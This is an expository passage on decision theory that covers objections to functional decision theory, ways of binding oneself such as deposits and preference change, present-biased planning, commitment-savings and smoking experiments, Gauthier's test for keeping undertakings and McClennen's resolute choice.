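Functional decision theory has few academic supporters, no more than a handful according to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a hostile blog post from June 2026. MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

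The functional theory implies that you should take Left, even though you can see the bomb there. As a policy, taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, which happens in one case in a trillion trillion. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is as bad for you as losing about $10²⁶.

MacAskill argues that any plausible theory must satisfy what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each option will bring, choose the one that brings the most. The functional theory violates this principle in Bomb, but it also does so when the traveller pays in the city or the woman leaves the $1,000 she can see. Its defenders had therefore already given up the principle before considering Bomb, though Bomb makes the loss from violating it much more vivid.

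One defender, commenting on MacAskill's essay, pointed out that the case does not specify what the simulated person sees. If she sees an empty Left box, the forecast is about what you would do without a bomb. Even updateless choice then lets you live, because your policy can be to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. MacAskill's conclusion requires a simulation in which Left appears to contain the bomb.

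Demski accepts the conclusion for that version. In his view, a decision problem must include some account of how people come to face it, and we should judge a choice by the probabilities in that account. By those probabilities, people who take Left do better, and you have been extremely unlucky. A defender might add that a good bet is still a good bet after it loses. Unlike a gambler who has lost, though, you can still take back your stake for $100, and the dispute is about whether you should.

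*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives a different reply. Someone who correctly predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42 relies on the same addition as the calculator. In the same way, the agent and the predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, and anyone who grants this must leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. The argument is strong when the agent can't see what is in the closed box. In Bomb, though, the agent knows the forecast, and taking Left would show that it was wrong, so the agent can't rely on the usual link between forecast and act.

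### Blackmail for a dollar

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives a more everyday example. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She predicts very reliably who pays, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed.

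How accurately she must predict refusals depends on the sums. Suppose she never threatens people she expects to refuse, but misjudges a refuser with probability e. A policy of refusing then costs e times the ruin on average, while a policy of paying costs the fee every time. If the fee is $1,000 and the ruin is $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing when e is below 0.1% and paying when it is above. If the fee is only $1, the threshold falls to one in a million.

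Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also doubts that followers of the functional theory do better in any straightforward sense. Among people who already have the blackmailer's letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count the letters they never receive.

Another of his examples, Procreation, separates functional decision theory from the idea of having a useful disposition oneself. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends having children. He already exists and would lose nothing by staying childless, but under the theory he must suppose that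 if he chose differently, everyone else who follows it, including his father, would have done so too.

### When two things run the same procedure

These verdicts all require supposing that a mathematical function gives a different output for an input than the one it must give, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they point out that mathematicians reason well enough about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

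Schwarz replies that mathematicians often derive a contradiction by supposing something impossible, and that anything follows from a contradiction. If the functional theory's suppositions worked that way, then supposing a different output in Newcomb's problem would imply that the box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. He asks why the woman shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who leaves the $1,000, which is an ordinary possibility. That would make the theory easier to understand and much closer to Gauthier's comparison of dispositions.

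MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means there what it means here, the foreign calculator computes something different from ours. If people there use the sign the opposite way, it computes the same thing in a different notation. Nothing in the machine determines which description is right, and he thinks nothing in a woman or the predictor's model of her determines whether the two run the same procedure.

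He also observes that most predictors would not model her. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where she comes from. Under the functional theory, this is a mere correlation, so she should take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this makes the theory much less appealing, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's methods. But its defenders can reasonably accept the result. An Englishwoman who became disposed to leave the $1,000 would still be English, so she would gain no more than the accountant whom the driver passes over for schoolteachers. Intermediate cases are harder for them. If a cause of the forecast changes gradually from something like a lesion into something like a mind, the recommended choice must switch from two boxes to one at some point, and it is hard to see why it should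 switch there.

### Which commitments to make

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by its results. They argue that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed it, because she would get more of what she wanted, and that it would then be strange if a different theory of rationality were correct.

MacAskill replies that this argument is about which decision procedure a person should have, whereas causal and evidential decision theory are accounts of which act is right. The two can differ. In chess, for example, a player wins by checkmate, but she does better by following rules of thumb about her queen and rooks. The best procedure for a daughter also depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of functional decision theory at the stake, her parents would hope that she followed something else. MacAskill prefers to apply causal decision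 theory separately to everything, including acts, rules and characters. On this view, the traveller should be someone who pays, even though paying is a mistake. This is close to Parfit's verdict.

Topper tested functional decision theory against rival theories in an artificial evolutionary environment, assuming that a good decision procedure always gives the same output for the same problem. He argues that the theory also does well in classic games, and that its advantages extend to human problems. But success in an evolutionary environment depends on a procedure's results over many encounters, so it would show only that the procedure is good to have, not that each act it recommends is rational.

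Success would not show that people need a new theory of choice, either. Schwarz notes that evolution could get similar behaviour by changing what people care about. Someone with fierce pride would rather expose a blackmailer than pay her, and someone who cares about her partner's prison sentence as much as her own will not betray him. Both can follow causal decision theory and do what they most prefer. Changing what people care about does not cover every case, since a proud and generous woman would still take both of Nozick's boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

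One can therefore accept much of functional decision theory's advice about which commitments to make, but reject it as a theory of which acts are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares would disagree, because they reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses. Both sides want the traveller in the desert to be someone who will pay, so the choice of word makes no difference there. It does matter at the cash machine if the driver misjudged him and he was never going to pay, because he already has the ride and adopting the policy now would cost him $1,000.

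## Ways of binding oneself and what they cost

A traveller who suspects that he would refuse to pay the driver can, if he sees the problem early enough, arrange things so that he will be unable to refuse or will not want to. He can do this without settling which theory of rational choice is true. The standard example is Ulysses, largely because of the social theorist Jon Elster. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore any later order to untie him.

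The ropes stopped Ulysses from acting on the Sirens' song but did not make it less tempting. While tied up, he could not control his ship and would have been helpless in a storm. He needed the wax in his crew's ears as much as the ropes, because the crew had to obey his earlier order and not his later one.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, imagines a more extreme device. A leader who needs to deter a nuclear attack puts on an exoskeleton that he cannot remove and that will force his finger onto the retaliation button if the attack comes. Because he would not press the button voluntarily, only his decision to put on the exoskeleton has to be rational. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, compares such cases to a man who puts slow-acting poison in someone's soup and repents once the victim has drunk it. There is no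 antidote, so he cannot prevent the death. He still killed freely, though he made no choice to kill after the victim drank the soup.

A device of this kind would satisfy the driver in the desert, who only wants her money. The traveller could hand her his bank card and tell her the code. But such a device would not satisfy the billionaire. If a machine were going to pour the toxin down the woman's throat, she would be certain to swallow it, but like Mele's Ted, she would still have to decide to drink it before she could win anything.

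### Raising the price of backing out

A penalty leaves a person free to refuse but makes refusing worse. Suppose the woman deposits an amount F with a solicitor, who will give it away unless she drinks the toxin. In the afternoon, drinking means suffering the illness, s, and refusing means losing F, so she will drink if F is larger than s. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can form the intention to drink. This works only if the contract allows such deposits, and Kavka's forbids them.

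If the illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000, a deposit of $10,001 is enough, provided she has judged the illness correctly. A deposit that she gets back costs her only the use of the money for a day. But if there is a chance e that an accident will keep her from drinking, she also loses eF on average, where F is the deposit, so a larger deposit protects her better against a change of heart but increases her expected loss from accidents.

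A contract or a bet brings in another person, and choosing that person is difficult. If her sister holds the deposit and has promised to burn it, both of them will prefer to cancel the arrangement when the time comes. Someone who gains from her failure, such as a rival who would receive the money, has no reason to let her off, but he has a reason to make her fail by hiding the vial.

### Whether a promise to oneself binds

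The woman could promise herself that she will drink, which costs nothing and needs no solicitor or sister. However, the person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it. Here she is both people, so she can release herself whenever she likes. A promise she can cancel at will does not seem to bind her at all.

Even if, as one could reply, she made the promise to last night's self and only that self can release her, it is hard to see why that self would insist on the illness. Last night's self wanted the promise only for the million dollars, which has now arrived.

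MacIntosh considers the suggestion that an intention is a promise to oneself. If the leader in the nuclear case cared about keeping promises, a promise would give him a reason to retaliate. But he cares only about minimizing harm, so it would not motivate him to retaliate after an attack. Because he knows this beforehand, he cannot make the promise sincerely. The recipient of the billionaire's offer has the same problem, since she takes no pride in keeping her word. A self-promise therefore helps people who already care about keeping such promises, who need help the least.

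### Staking one's trust in oneself

There may still be a forward-looking reason to keep a promise to oneself. A person who can rely on her own resolutions can do many things that would otherwise be impossible or require ropes and deposits. If she lets herself off today, she may not believe herself next time. By promising herself to drink, she stakes that trust on whether she does. The psychologist George Ainslie called such arrangements private side bets.

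The stake has to be worth more than the illness. Suppose that after each offer there is a chance p of another one like it. Suppose also that a woman who drinks will be able to form the intention again, while a woman who once refuses never will. If W is the value of keeping her self-trust, then

W = p(M − s + W)

W = p(M − s)/(1 − p).

Drinking is worthwhile when W is larger than s, which simplifies to p > s/M. With a prize (M) of $1,000,000 and an illness as bad as losing $10,000 (s), she should drink if the chance of another offer (p) is more than 1%.

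This reasoning fails if she knows that today's decision is her last, because she then has no future in which to use her self-trust. It also fails if only toxin offers are at stake and she knows exactly how many are coming. If there will be five, she will have no reason to drink on the fifth, so she won't be able to form the intention then. Drinking on the fourth therefore can't protect her ability to form it on the fifth, and the same argument applies to the third, the second and the first.

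The assumption that one refusal destroys her self-trust is also doubtful. She might conclude only that she does not drink toxins after the money has arrived, and still trust herself to exercise and save. If she treats all her resolutions as one, every decision to keep or break one puts them all at risk, and she may feel obliged to keep a foolish resolution to protect the rest.

She might instead value, for its own sake, being someone who keeps her resolutions, and see her earlier and later selves as partners in a single life. She would then have a reason to drink even on her last day. But in each of these cases, drinking brings her something she values more than avoiding the illness, so it is no longer a costly act, just as helping was not costly for the farmer who stayed on his farm.

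### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh (1991) thinks the woman should change her preferences directly. *Preference's Progress* proposes that a set of preferences is rational to have only if no other set would do more to satisfy it. Her present preferences fail this test because they rank a million dollars far above avoiding a day's illness, and she would get the money if she came to want, above all, to drink the toxin whenever she had been paid for intending to.

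MacIntosh developed this proposal because he found a flaw in Gauthier's. If a constrained maximizer's preferences stay as they were, the reasoning that supported adopting her disposition supports dropping it as soon as her partner has cooperated. Her partner can foresee this, so he won't cooperate. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. Changing her preferences avoids this problem, because going back to the old ones would prevent her from doing what she now most wants to do.

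MacIntosh applies the same solution to threats. The leader who wants to minimise harm comes to want harm minimised unless someone attacks him, in which case he wants to retaliate. Kavka and Lewis had considered a similar idea and objected that a new desire to retaliate might conflict with the leader's other desires, so that retaliating would still be irrational overall. MacIntosh answers that the leader must revise all his desires together, so that after an attack he prefers retaliation to everything else.

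The new preference is meant to be narrow, so it gives the leader no reason to retaliate if he learns that no threat could have deterred this enemy. It also doesn't have to be permanent. MacIntosh imagines a busybody who, after the attack, offers to retaliate himself if the leader becomes a pacifist. The leader's new preferences would then give him a good reason to become one. Even so, the possible harm is enormous. If deterrence fails, a man who wanted to spare lives now wants to take them, and he no longer has the scruples that might have stopped him.

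Changing a preference to get something can also keep you from enjoying it. In MacIntosh's Gift Dilemma, someone will give you an object you badly want, but only if you come to badly want not to have it. He thinks changing can still be rational, because a preference is satisfied when the thing happens, whether or not you are there to enjoy it. A man may want his family to inherit his money, for example. But if you also want to enjoy the object, the change defeats its purpose. The toxin case is easier in this respect, because the woman can go on wanting and enjoying the million.

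#### Whether it can be done at will

A pill or a hypnotist might produce the new preferences, but the billionaire's contract rules out hypnosis and would presumably rule out the pill. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational person would need neither. She comes to want to do an act when she sees that it will bring about something she wants, and her beliefs change when she gets new evidence. In his view, her desires would change just as automatically once she saw that having different desires would better serve her current ones. People whose desires don't change this way would need technology, and their lives would probably go less well.

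These comparisons support him less well than he suggests. A person comes to want to see the dentist because the visit will cure her toothache, which is something good about the visit. She comes to believe it is raining because she has evidence of rain. The million dollars is a benefit of wanting to drink the toxin, not a good feature of drinking it or evidence about it. People seem no better at acquiring a desire for the sake of such a benefit than Kavka's man was at believing it was raining when the street was dry.

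MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call it bad faith to revise one's aims for this sort of reason, but he thinks that theories forbidding it contradict themselves. His argument applies to a theory that requires people to do whatever advances their desires and forbids them to intend any act that does not advance them. If the leader could visit a brainwasher who would make him intend to retaliate, the theory would require the visit, because it would probably prevent a war. MacIntosh argues that the theory would also forbid the visit, because it would produce a forbidden intention. Parfit would regard this as another case of rational irrationality rather than a contradiction.

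#### Whether it solves the problem

If the change succeeds, the woman always does what she most prefers at the time, from forming the intention to drinking the toxin. MacIntosh has described how she might become someone who no longer prefers to avoid the illness, but he has not shown that someone who still has that preference should drink.

That may be all she needs in practice, although Darwall's reservation about the Self-interest Theory applies to her new preferences too.

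### Predicting one's own choices

Someone who can't change what she wants can still make a sophisticated choice. She predicts what she will later choose, then picks the best plan that she will actually follow. If she receives the billionaire's offer, she predicts that she would pour the toxin away, so she gives up on winning by resolve alone and asks what binding herself would cost. If the contract allowed binding at a price k, she would end up with M − s − k, so she would pay anything up to M − s.

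Economists usually study sophisticated choice in people who give too much weight to the present. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, model such a person as someone who multiplies any immediate cost or reward by a factor b larger than 1, and counts later ones at their real value. One of their examples, adapted from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, involves a task that gets harder each day. Here it is with numbers filled in, for a woman who has to write a report:

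```
Thursday:  write it now (2 hours)
           or wait
             |
             Friday:  write it now (3 hours)
                      or wait
                        |
                        Saturday:  write it (4.5 hours)
```

Suppose b is 2. On Thursday, writing the report now feels like 4 hours of work, while writing it on Friday looks like 3. A naive person assumes she will do it on Friday, so she waits. But on Friday the 3 hours feel like 6, and Saturday's 4.5 look better, so she waits again and loses most of her Saturday.

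A sophisticated person has the same bias, but she reasons backward from the end of the decision tree. She sees that she would put the report off on Friday, so waiting on Thursday means working for 4.5 hours on Saturday. That is worse than the 4 hours that Thursday's work feels like, so she writes the report on Thursday, which takes only 2 hours.

The example also shows how binding can backfire. A Friday deadline would help the naive person, who would finish in 3 hours instead of 4.5, but it would hurt the sophisticated one. Because she could now wait on Thursday without risking Saturday, she would do so and spend 3 hours on the report instead of 2.

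When the aim is to keep costs down, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a sophisticated person never pays more than b times the lowest possible cost, however complicated the task. A naive person can do exponentially worse. When the aim is to collect rewards, the positions are reversed. Suppose a prize is worth $1 today and grows by 90% a day for ten days, and the woman can take it only once. If she waited until the end, she would get about $613. With b equal to 2, this is what happens:

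| | When she takes the prize | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without the bias | Day 10 | $613 |
| Naive | Day 9 | $323 |
| Sophisticated | Today | $1 |

On day 9 the prize is worth $323, which feels like $645 because she can have it at once, so she would take it rather than wait for $613. The sophisticated person knows this, so on day 8 she is choosing between that day's prize and day 9's. Day 9's prize is only 1.9 times as large, and the present counts double, so she would take day 8's. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so she takes the dollar at the start. If the prize grew for twenty days, she would still take $1 and miss about $376,000. The fraction of the best possible reward she collects shrinks exponentially with the number of days. The naive person does well because she wrongly believes that she will wait until the end, and in this model she always gets at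 least 1/b of the best possible reward.

A small amount of binding would solve the sophisticated person's problem. If she could rule out taking the prize on day 9, she would expect to reach day 10, and the $613 prize then is worth waiting for on every earlier day. Raising the final prize by about $33 would also work. More generally, Kleinberg and colleagues show that removing a small, well-chosen share of the options reduces the worst-case loss from exponential to something far milder.

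Neither remedy depends on drinking a toxin for no benefit. The woman with the growing prize fails because she overvalues immediate rewards, though on most days she wants her later self to wait. The recipient of the billionaire's offer need not have this bias. She predicts that she will refuse to drink because she expects to judge the afternoon's choice correctly by its consequences, and that prediction loses her the money.

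### Savers and smokers

Two experiments with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank in the Philippines, tested how people bind themselves against real temptations. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed a savings account that barred withdrawals until a month the customer chose, or until the customer had saved a chosen amount. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the only advantage it offered.

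The researchers randomly assigned about 4,000 clients to three groups. Half received the offer, a quarter received a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a quarter received no contact. The main analysis covers the 1,777 clients whom a survey team had interviewed. Of the 710 who received the offer, 202 (28.4%) opened an account.

After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to the offer than among those with no contact. As a percentage of starting savings, growth was about 81 percentage points higher. These averages include the many people who turned the account down. The estimate is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level, and the difference from the group that received encouraging visits was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger on how many people increased their savings.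 Clients assigned to the offer were 10.2 percentage points more likely to do so than those with no contact, and 5.6 points more likely than those who had only been visited.

Customers could withdraw early from the locked account for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if they had documents to prove it. Ashraf and colleagues point out that someone saving towards a fixed amount could also borrow the rest from a friend for five minutes, withdraw everything and repay the friend, though they found no sign that anyone did. The account didn't require customers to add money after opening it, and after twelve months half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

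Smoking is a harder test. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a contract that bank representatives offered to smokers in the street. Smokers who accepted paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back without interest. If they failed or did not turn up, the bank gave it all to charity. They put in an average of 550 pesos (about $11), roughly a fifth of a month's income.

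Only 11% of the smokers signed. Even so, six months after the contracts had ended, smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test than smokers in the control group, depending on how one counts those who were not tested. In the control group, between 8.9% and 14.7% had stopped, so the offer raised the number of people who quit by more than a third. This later test is also the more convincing one. By then the bank had returned or given away the deposits, so nobody had money riding on the result, and nobody could prepare by giving up cigarettes for a few days. (Karlan was president of a company that offered commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as they disclosed.)

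#### Whether people know what they need

Of the smokers who signed, 66% failed to quit and lost their deposits. Giné and colleagues suggest that some may have been overconfident, or only partly aware of how tempted they would be to smoke. Others may have understood themselves well and used the contract to make a serious attempt that they knew might fail. Those who failed had also deposited less, which limited their losses but may have contributed to their failure.

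Other evidence suggests that people have partial self-knowledge. In the savings experiment, women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the near future than the distant future were more likely to open the locked account, as one would expect if they had noticed this about themselves. The result for men was similar but not statistically significant. Giné and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, in which 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their own coursework. The deadlines improved their work, but the students did not always choose the best ones.

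Kleinberg and colleagues consider people who know they are present-biased but misjudge how strong the bias is. When the aim is to keep costs down, overestimating the bias is safer than underestimating it. People who underestimate it can do as badly as someone who is completely naive. Those who overestimate it, believing it is b′ when it is really b, never incur more than b′ times the lowest possible cost.

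#### Why the toxin case is different

The savers and smokers bound themselves to acts that were good for them. A woman who leaves her money in the bank has it for her child's school fees, and a man who gives up smoking is healthier whether or not he gets his deposit back. They were at risk of giving in to temptation and regretting it, and the restriction or the deposit helped them resist. Their success is evidence that binding can protect a person's considered judgement from a passing desire.

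The woman who receives the billionaire's offer has no passing desire to guard against. A deposit would make her drink the toxin, as it made some smokers quit, but it would be her only reason to drink it. The smokers still had their health to think of after the bank had settled their deposits, and many who had quit were still not smoking six months later.

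## Carrying out the act because the whole plan was best

A woman who has left a large deposit with a solicitor drinks the toxin because losing the deposit would be worse than drinking. Her decision the night before need not give her any reason to drink. Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, calls devices like Ulysses's ropes external commitment, because we can explain what a person later does without treating the earlier decision as a reason for it. Gauthier and McClennen make the bolder claim that a decision can give a person a reason to carry it out if it belonged to the best plan she could adopt, even when nothing forces her to and she has nothing left to gain.

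### Why the farmer cannot give his word

Suppose the neighbour's help would save Gauthier's farmer five days of work, and helping in return would take him three. If both men help, the farmer is two days better off than if he harvests alone. If he takes the help and leaves for Florida, he is five days better off. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor liar, so he will get help only by giving a sincere assurance. (Gauthier avoids the word "promise" because he wants to leave moral obligations out of the argument.)

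To assure his neighbour sincerely, the farmer has to intend to help and believe that he will. On the forward-looking theory, he knows that after his own harvest he will have a good reason to leave and no reason to stay. He also considers himself rational, so he expects to leave and can't sincerely say that he will help. His neighbour stays at home, and the farmer loses the two days he could have saved.

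Someone might say that this is the best a rational man in the farmer's position can do. A man who was fond of his neighbour would do better, but so would a man with stronger arms. Gauthier rejects the comparison because weak arms limit what the farmer can do, whereas being rational concerns how he chooses among the things he can do. He is able to help with the second harvest, and he would if he saw enough reason to. Only his belief about his future reasons prevents him from giving the assurance, so Gauthier asks whether that belief is correct.

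A defender of the forward-looking theory could say that the reasons change weight over time. Helping's place in the best plan would count most this week, and the three days it takes would count most in two weeks. But the farmer already knows how he will weigh the reasons later, so his assurance is insincere now. In Gauthier's view, the defender then has to resort to rational irrationality and advise the farmer to convince himself, falsely, that helping will be rational.

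### From ways of deliberating to acts

Gauthier thinks this advice relies on a mistaken comparison with belief. A belief is true or false however we arrived at it, and we judge methods of inquiry by how well they lead us to the truth. Similarly, on the forward-looking theory, the right act is the one with the best consequences from now on, and a way of deliberating is good if it finds that act.

Gauthier denies that acts have an independent standard of this kind. The farmer wants his life to go well, and how he deliberates affects both which acts he chooses and which acts are possible for him. If his way of deliberating leads him to honour assurances, he can give them. Gauthier therefore judges ways of deliberating by their total effect, including the options they open up, and calls an act rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. Helping with the second harvest is rational by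 this standard, even though leaving would be better for the farmer from then on.

Gauthier cites John Rawls's distinction between procedures that can reach the wrong result and procedures that can't. A criminal trial can reach the wrong result because the verdict doesn't determine whether the defendant committed the crime, whereas a fair lottery can't pick the wrong winner because only the draw makes a ticket the winning one. Deliberation is like the trial on the forward-looking theory and more like the lottery on Gauthier's, although he still has reason to prefer some ways of deliberating because people who use them do better.

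### A test for keeping to an undertaking

This is another transfer claim, because an act gets its rationality from a way of deliberating that is worth having. But Gauthier does not think that people should carry out everything they have sincerely undertaken. When the time comes to act, his test has four steps:

1. Find the acts that are compatible with what one sincerely undertook. An act is compatible if one could have given the undertaking while consciously intending that act.
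2. Take the best of these acts and estimate how well one's life goes if one does it, counting any benefits the undertaking has already brought.
3. Estimate how well one's life would have gone with no such undertaking.
4. If keeping to the undertaking leaves one at least as well off, do the act from step 2. Otherwise the undertaking was foolish, and one should do whatever is best from now on.

The life in step 3 may no longer be available. Gauthier uses it only to decide whether the undertaking still counts. Here are his main examples, with some amounts filled in and the illness again as bad as losing $10,000:

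| Undertaking | If one keeps to it | With no undertaking | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The farmer's assurance, after his neighbour has helped | 2 days saved | 0 | Help |
| The intention to drink the toxin, once the money has arrived | $990,000 | $0 | Drink |
| A promise to meet a friend "come what may", made while forgetting a vital interview | No time to prepare for the interview | Time to prepare | Break the promise |
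| An offer of $100 for an object worth $120 to the buyer, which the seller would have sold for $50 | $20 gained | $0 | Pay |

The promise and the purchase show why Gauthier did not choose a simpler test. If people had to carry out every undertaking, the person in the third row would have to ruin his interview for the sake of a meeting that hardly matters. Gauthier considers requiring them to carry out only the undertakings that were rational to give. But the buyer should have known that $50 was enough, so it wasn't rational for him to offer $100. This rule would therefore let him take the object and pay nothing, and sellers who knew he reasoned like this would refuse to deal with him. Comparing each undertaking with no undertaking gives the right answer in both cases.

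Gauthier supports this result in the toxin case with another comparison. Imagine that just before midnight the woman could have someone strap her to a couch, with a tube in her mouth that releases the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of her intention, a miserable night and a day's illness would be well worth enduring for a million dollars. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks it is the better means. His opponent can agree with all of this and still say that drinking is irrational if nobody has strapped her down. The comparison shows how much the decision is worth, but it doesn't show whether drinking is rational, because the woman on the couch has no later choice to make.

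The test also depends on the scanner being reliable, as Kavka's is. Suppose instead that it misses one real intention in twenty. Someone who would drink regardless expects 0.95 × $1,000,000 − $10,000, or $940,000. But if the scanner misses the intention of someone who follows Gauthier's test, drinking would leave her $10,000 worse off than if she had never formed it, so she should pour the toxin away. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can intend only to drink if the money arrives. If the billionaire insists on an unconditional intention, she gets no money.

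### An assurance worth giving that the test blocks

Gauthier describes the same difficulty in a version of the harvest story where luck determines what mutual help is worth to the farmer. These are the values for each man:

| | Neighbour | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 9 | 5 |
| Both help, good luck (80%) | 10 | 8 |
| Both help, bad luck (20%) | 10 | 0 |
| The farmer takes the help and gives none | 0 | 10 |

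If the farmer gives an assurance and always honours it, he expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than the 5 he gets if neither man helps. But if his luck is bad, helping leaves him with 0, so by the test he should break his word. The only promise he can sincerely make, then, is to help if his luck is good. His neighbour would expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 from that deal and has 9 without it, so he declines, and the farmer gets 5.

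The test applies in the same way to the coin case. Once the coin has landed on tails, a woman who had committed to pay would be $100 worse off if she paid than if she had never made the commitment. Under the test, she should therefore keep her money, even though the commitment was worth $4,950 to her before the toss.

In earlier work, Gauthier had held that a person should honour any assurance that it was rational to give in the light of what she then knew. On that view, the unlucky farmer helps and gets 0. Gauthier gave it up because the farmer now knows something he did not know before, that the assurance has made his life worse. To help anyway would be to ignore this knowledge. (Gauthier later recovers some risky assurances by letting a person treat them as part of a general policy.)

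This change weakens Gauthier's complaint that people who follow the forward-looking theory may do worse than they could have. The farmer who follows Gauthier's test gets 5 when he could have expected 6.4, and he too loses because he foresees how he will reason later. Gauthier admits this and concludes that no account of reasons can make a person's life go best as judged from every point in time. He claims only that his own account reduces the loss.

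An anonymous referee pointed out to Gauthier that side effects create a further problem. Suppose that while the neighbour is helping, his cart damages the farmer's well, which takes four days to repair. The farmer has saved five days and would spend three helping in return, so honouring his assurance would leave him two days worse off than harvesting alone. Under the test, he need not help, although his neighbour did exactly what they had agreed. Gauthier thinks that his account of policies can deal with such cases but doesn't work out how.

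### Resolute choice and separability

McClennen calls his proposal resolute choice. Resolute people adopt the best whole plan and then carry it out, even when they would now do better by deviating. A resolute farmer could therefore assure his neighbour that he will help him, and then do so. To allow this, McClennen rejects separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. According to Verbeek, McClennen regarded this restriction as the main defect of standard rational choice theory.

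A comparison of two women shows how natural separability is. Each has a million dollars in the bank and a vial of toxin in front of her, but one got her money by intending to drink the toxin and the other inherited hers. They face the same options with the same consequences, so separability requires the same choice from both. Nobody thinks the heiress should drink, so by separability the other woman shouldn't either. McClennen can reply that only the woman who formed the intention is partway through a plan.

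Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives an example in which separability is costly even though nobody is reading the chooser's mind. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A woman dislikes unknown odds, so she values a bet on black or on yellow as if its chance of winning were only one in four. With amounts filled in, she faces this tree:

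```
Down:  $1, plus $100 if the coin and ball are
       heads and black, or tails and yellow

Up:    toss a coin
         |
         heads:  bet on red      ($100 if red)
         |       or on black     ($2, plus $100 if black)
         |
         tails:  bet on red      ($100 if red)
                 or on yellow    ($2, plus $100 if yellow)
```

Her best plan at the start is to go Up, then bet on black after heads and on yellow after tails. Before the toss, this plan has exactly a one-third chance of winning, because it gives her half the chance of black plus half the chance of yellow. She values it at $2 + $33.33 = $35.33. But after heads, she faces a plain bet on black, which she values at $2 + $25 = $27. Red is worth $33.33 to her, so she would rather switch. After tails, she would switch from yellow to red for the same reason.

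A sophisticated chooser foresees both switches, so Up is worth only $33.33 to her, and she chooses Down, which is worth $34.33. Yet Down pays exactly $1 less than the plan she gave up, however the coin and the ball turn out. A resolute chooser goes Up, keeps to the plan and gets the extra dollar.

Now suppose that Down pays nothing, and that after tails she can bet on black again but not on yellow. Betting on black both times would expose her to the unknown odds, so her best plan is to bet on red both times. After heads, she has the same two bets as in the first tree, but a resolute chooser now takes red instead of black. Her choice therefore depends on something that can no longer happen, which violates separability.

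A defender of separability can blame the woman's loss on her dislike of unknown odds. Jaffray notes that someone who maximizes expected utility and updates her probabilities in the standard way will never want to abandon her original plan in such a tree. Such a person satisfies separability and loses nothing by it. The toxin case is harder to dismiss this way. The recipient of the billionaire's offer may have ordinary attitudes to risk, but separability still costs her money because the scanner responds to her plan.

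#### Why the later self should go along

McClennen describes resolute choice as cooperation between a person's present self and her future selves. Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate. In game theory, sophisticated choice results when each self pursues its own preferences and expects the others to do the same. Jaffray suggests that cooperation is easier for selves than for strangers, because they share many interests and can't hide their intentions from one another.

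In the toxin case, these advantages don't help much. The afternoon self shares in the million dollars, but she will have it whether or not she drinks. She is like the farmer whose neighbour has already helped him. If he has no reason to return the help, it is unclear why she should have a reason to drink, and calling her a partner of last night's self does not give her one.

The cooperative picture also leaves it unclear how much a later self has to accept. Jaffray treats obedience to the first self as only one form of resolute choice and explores weaker ones. In one of these, each self merely refuses any act that belongs only to dominated plans. A plan is dominated if some other plan never does worse and sometimes does better. This rule protects a person from paying repeatedly to return to where she started, and from paying to avoid information. But Jaffray shows that the selves can still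 follow a dominated plan, because each can pick an act from a different undominated plan. They have to cooperate more closely to rule this out.

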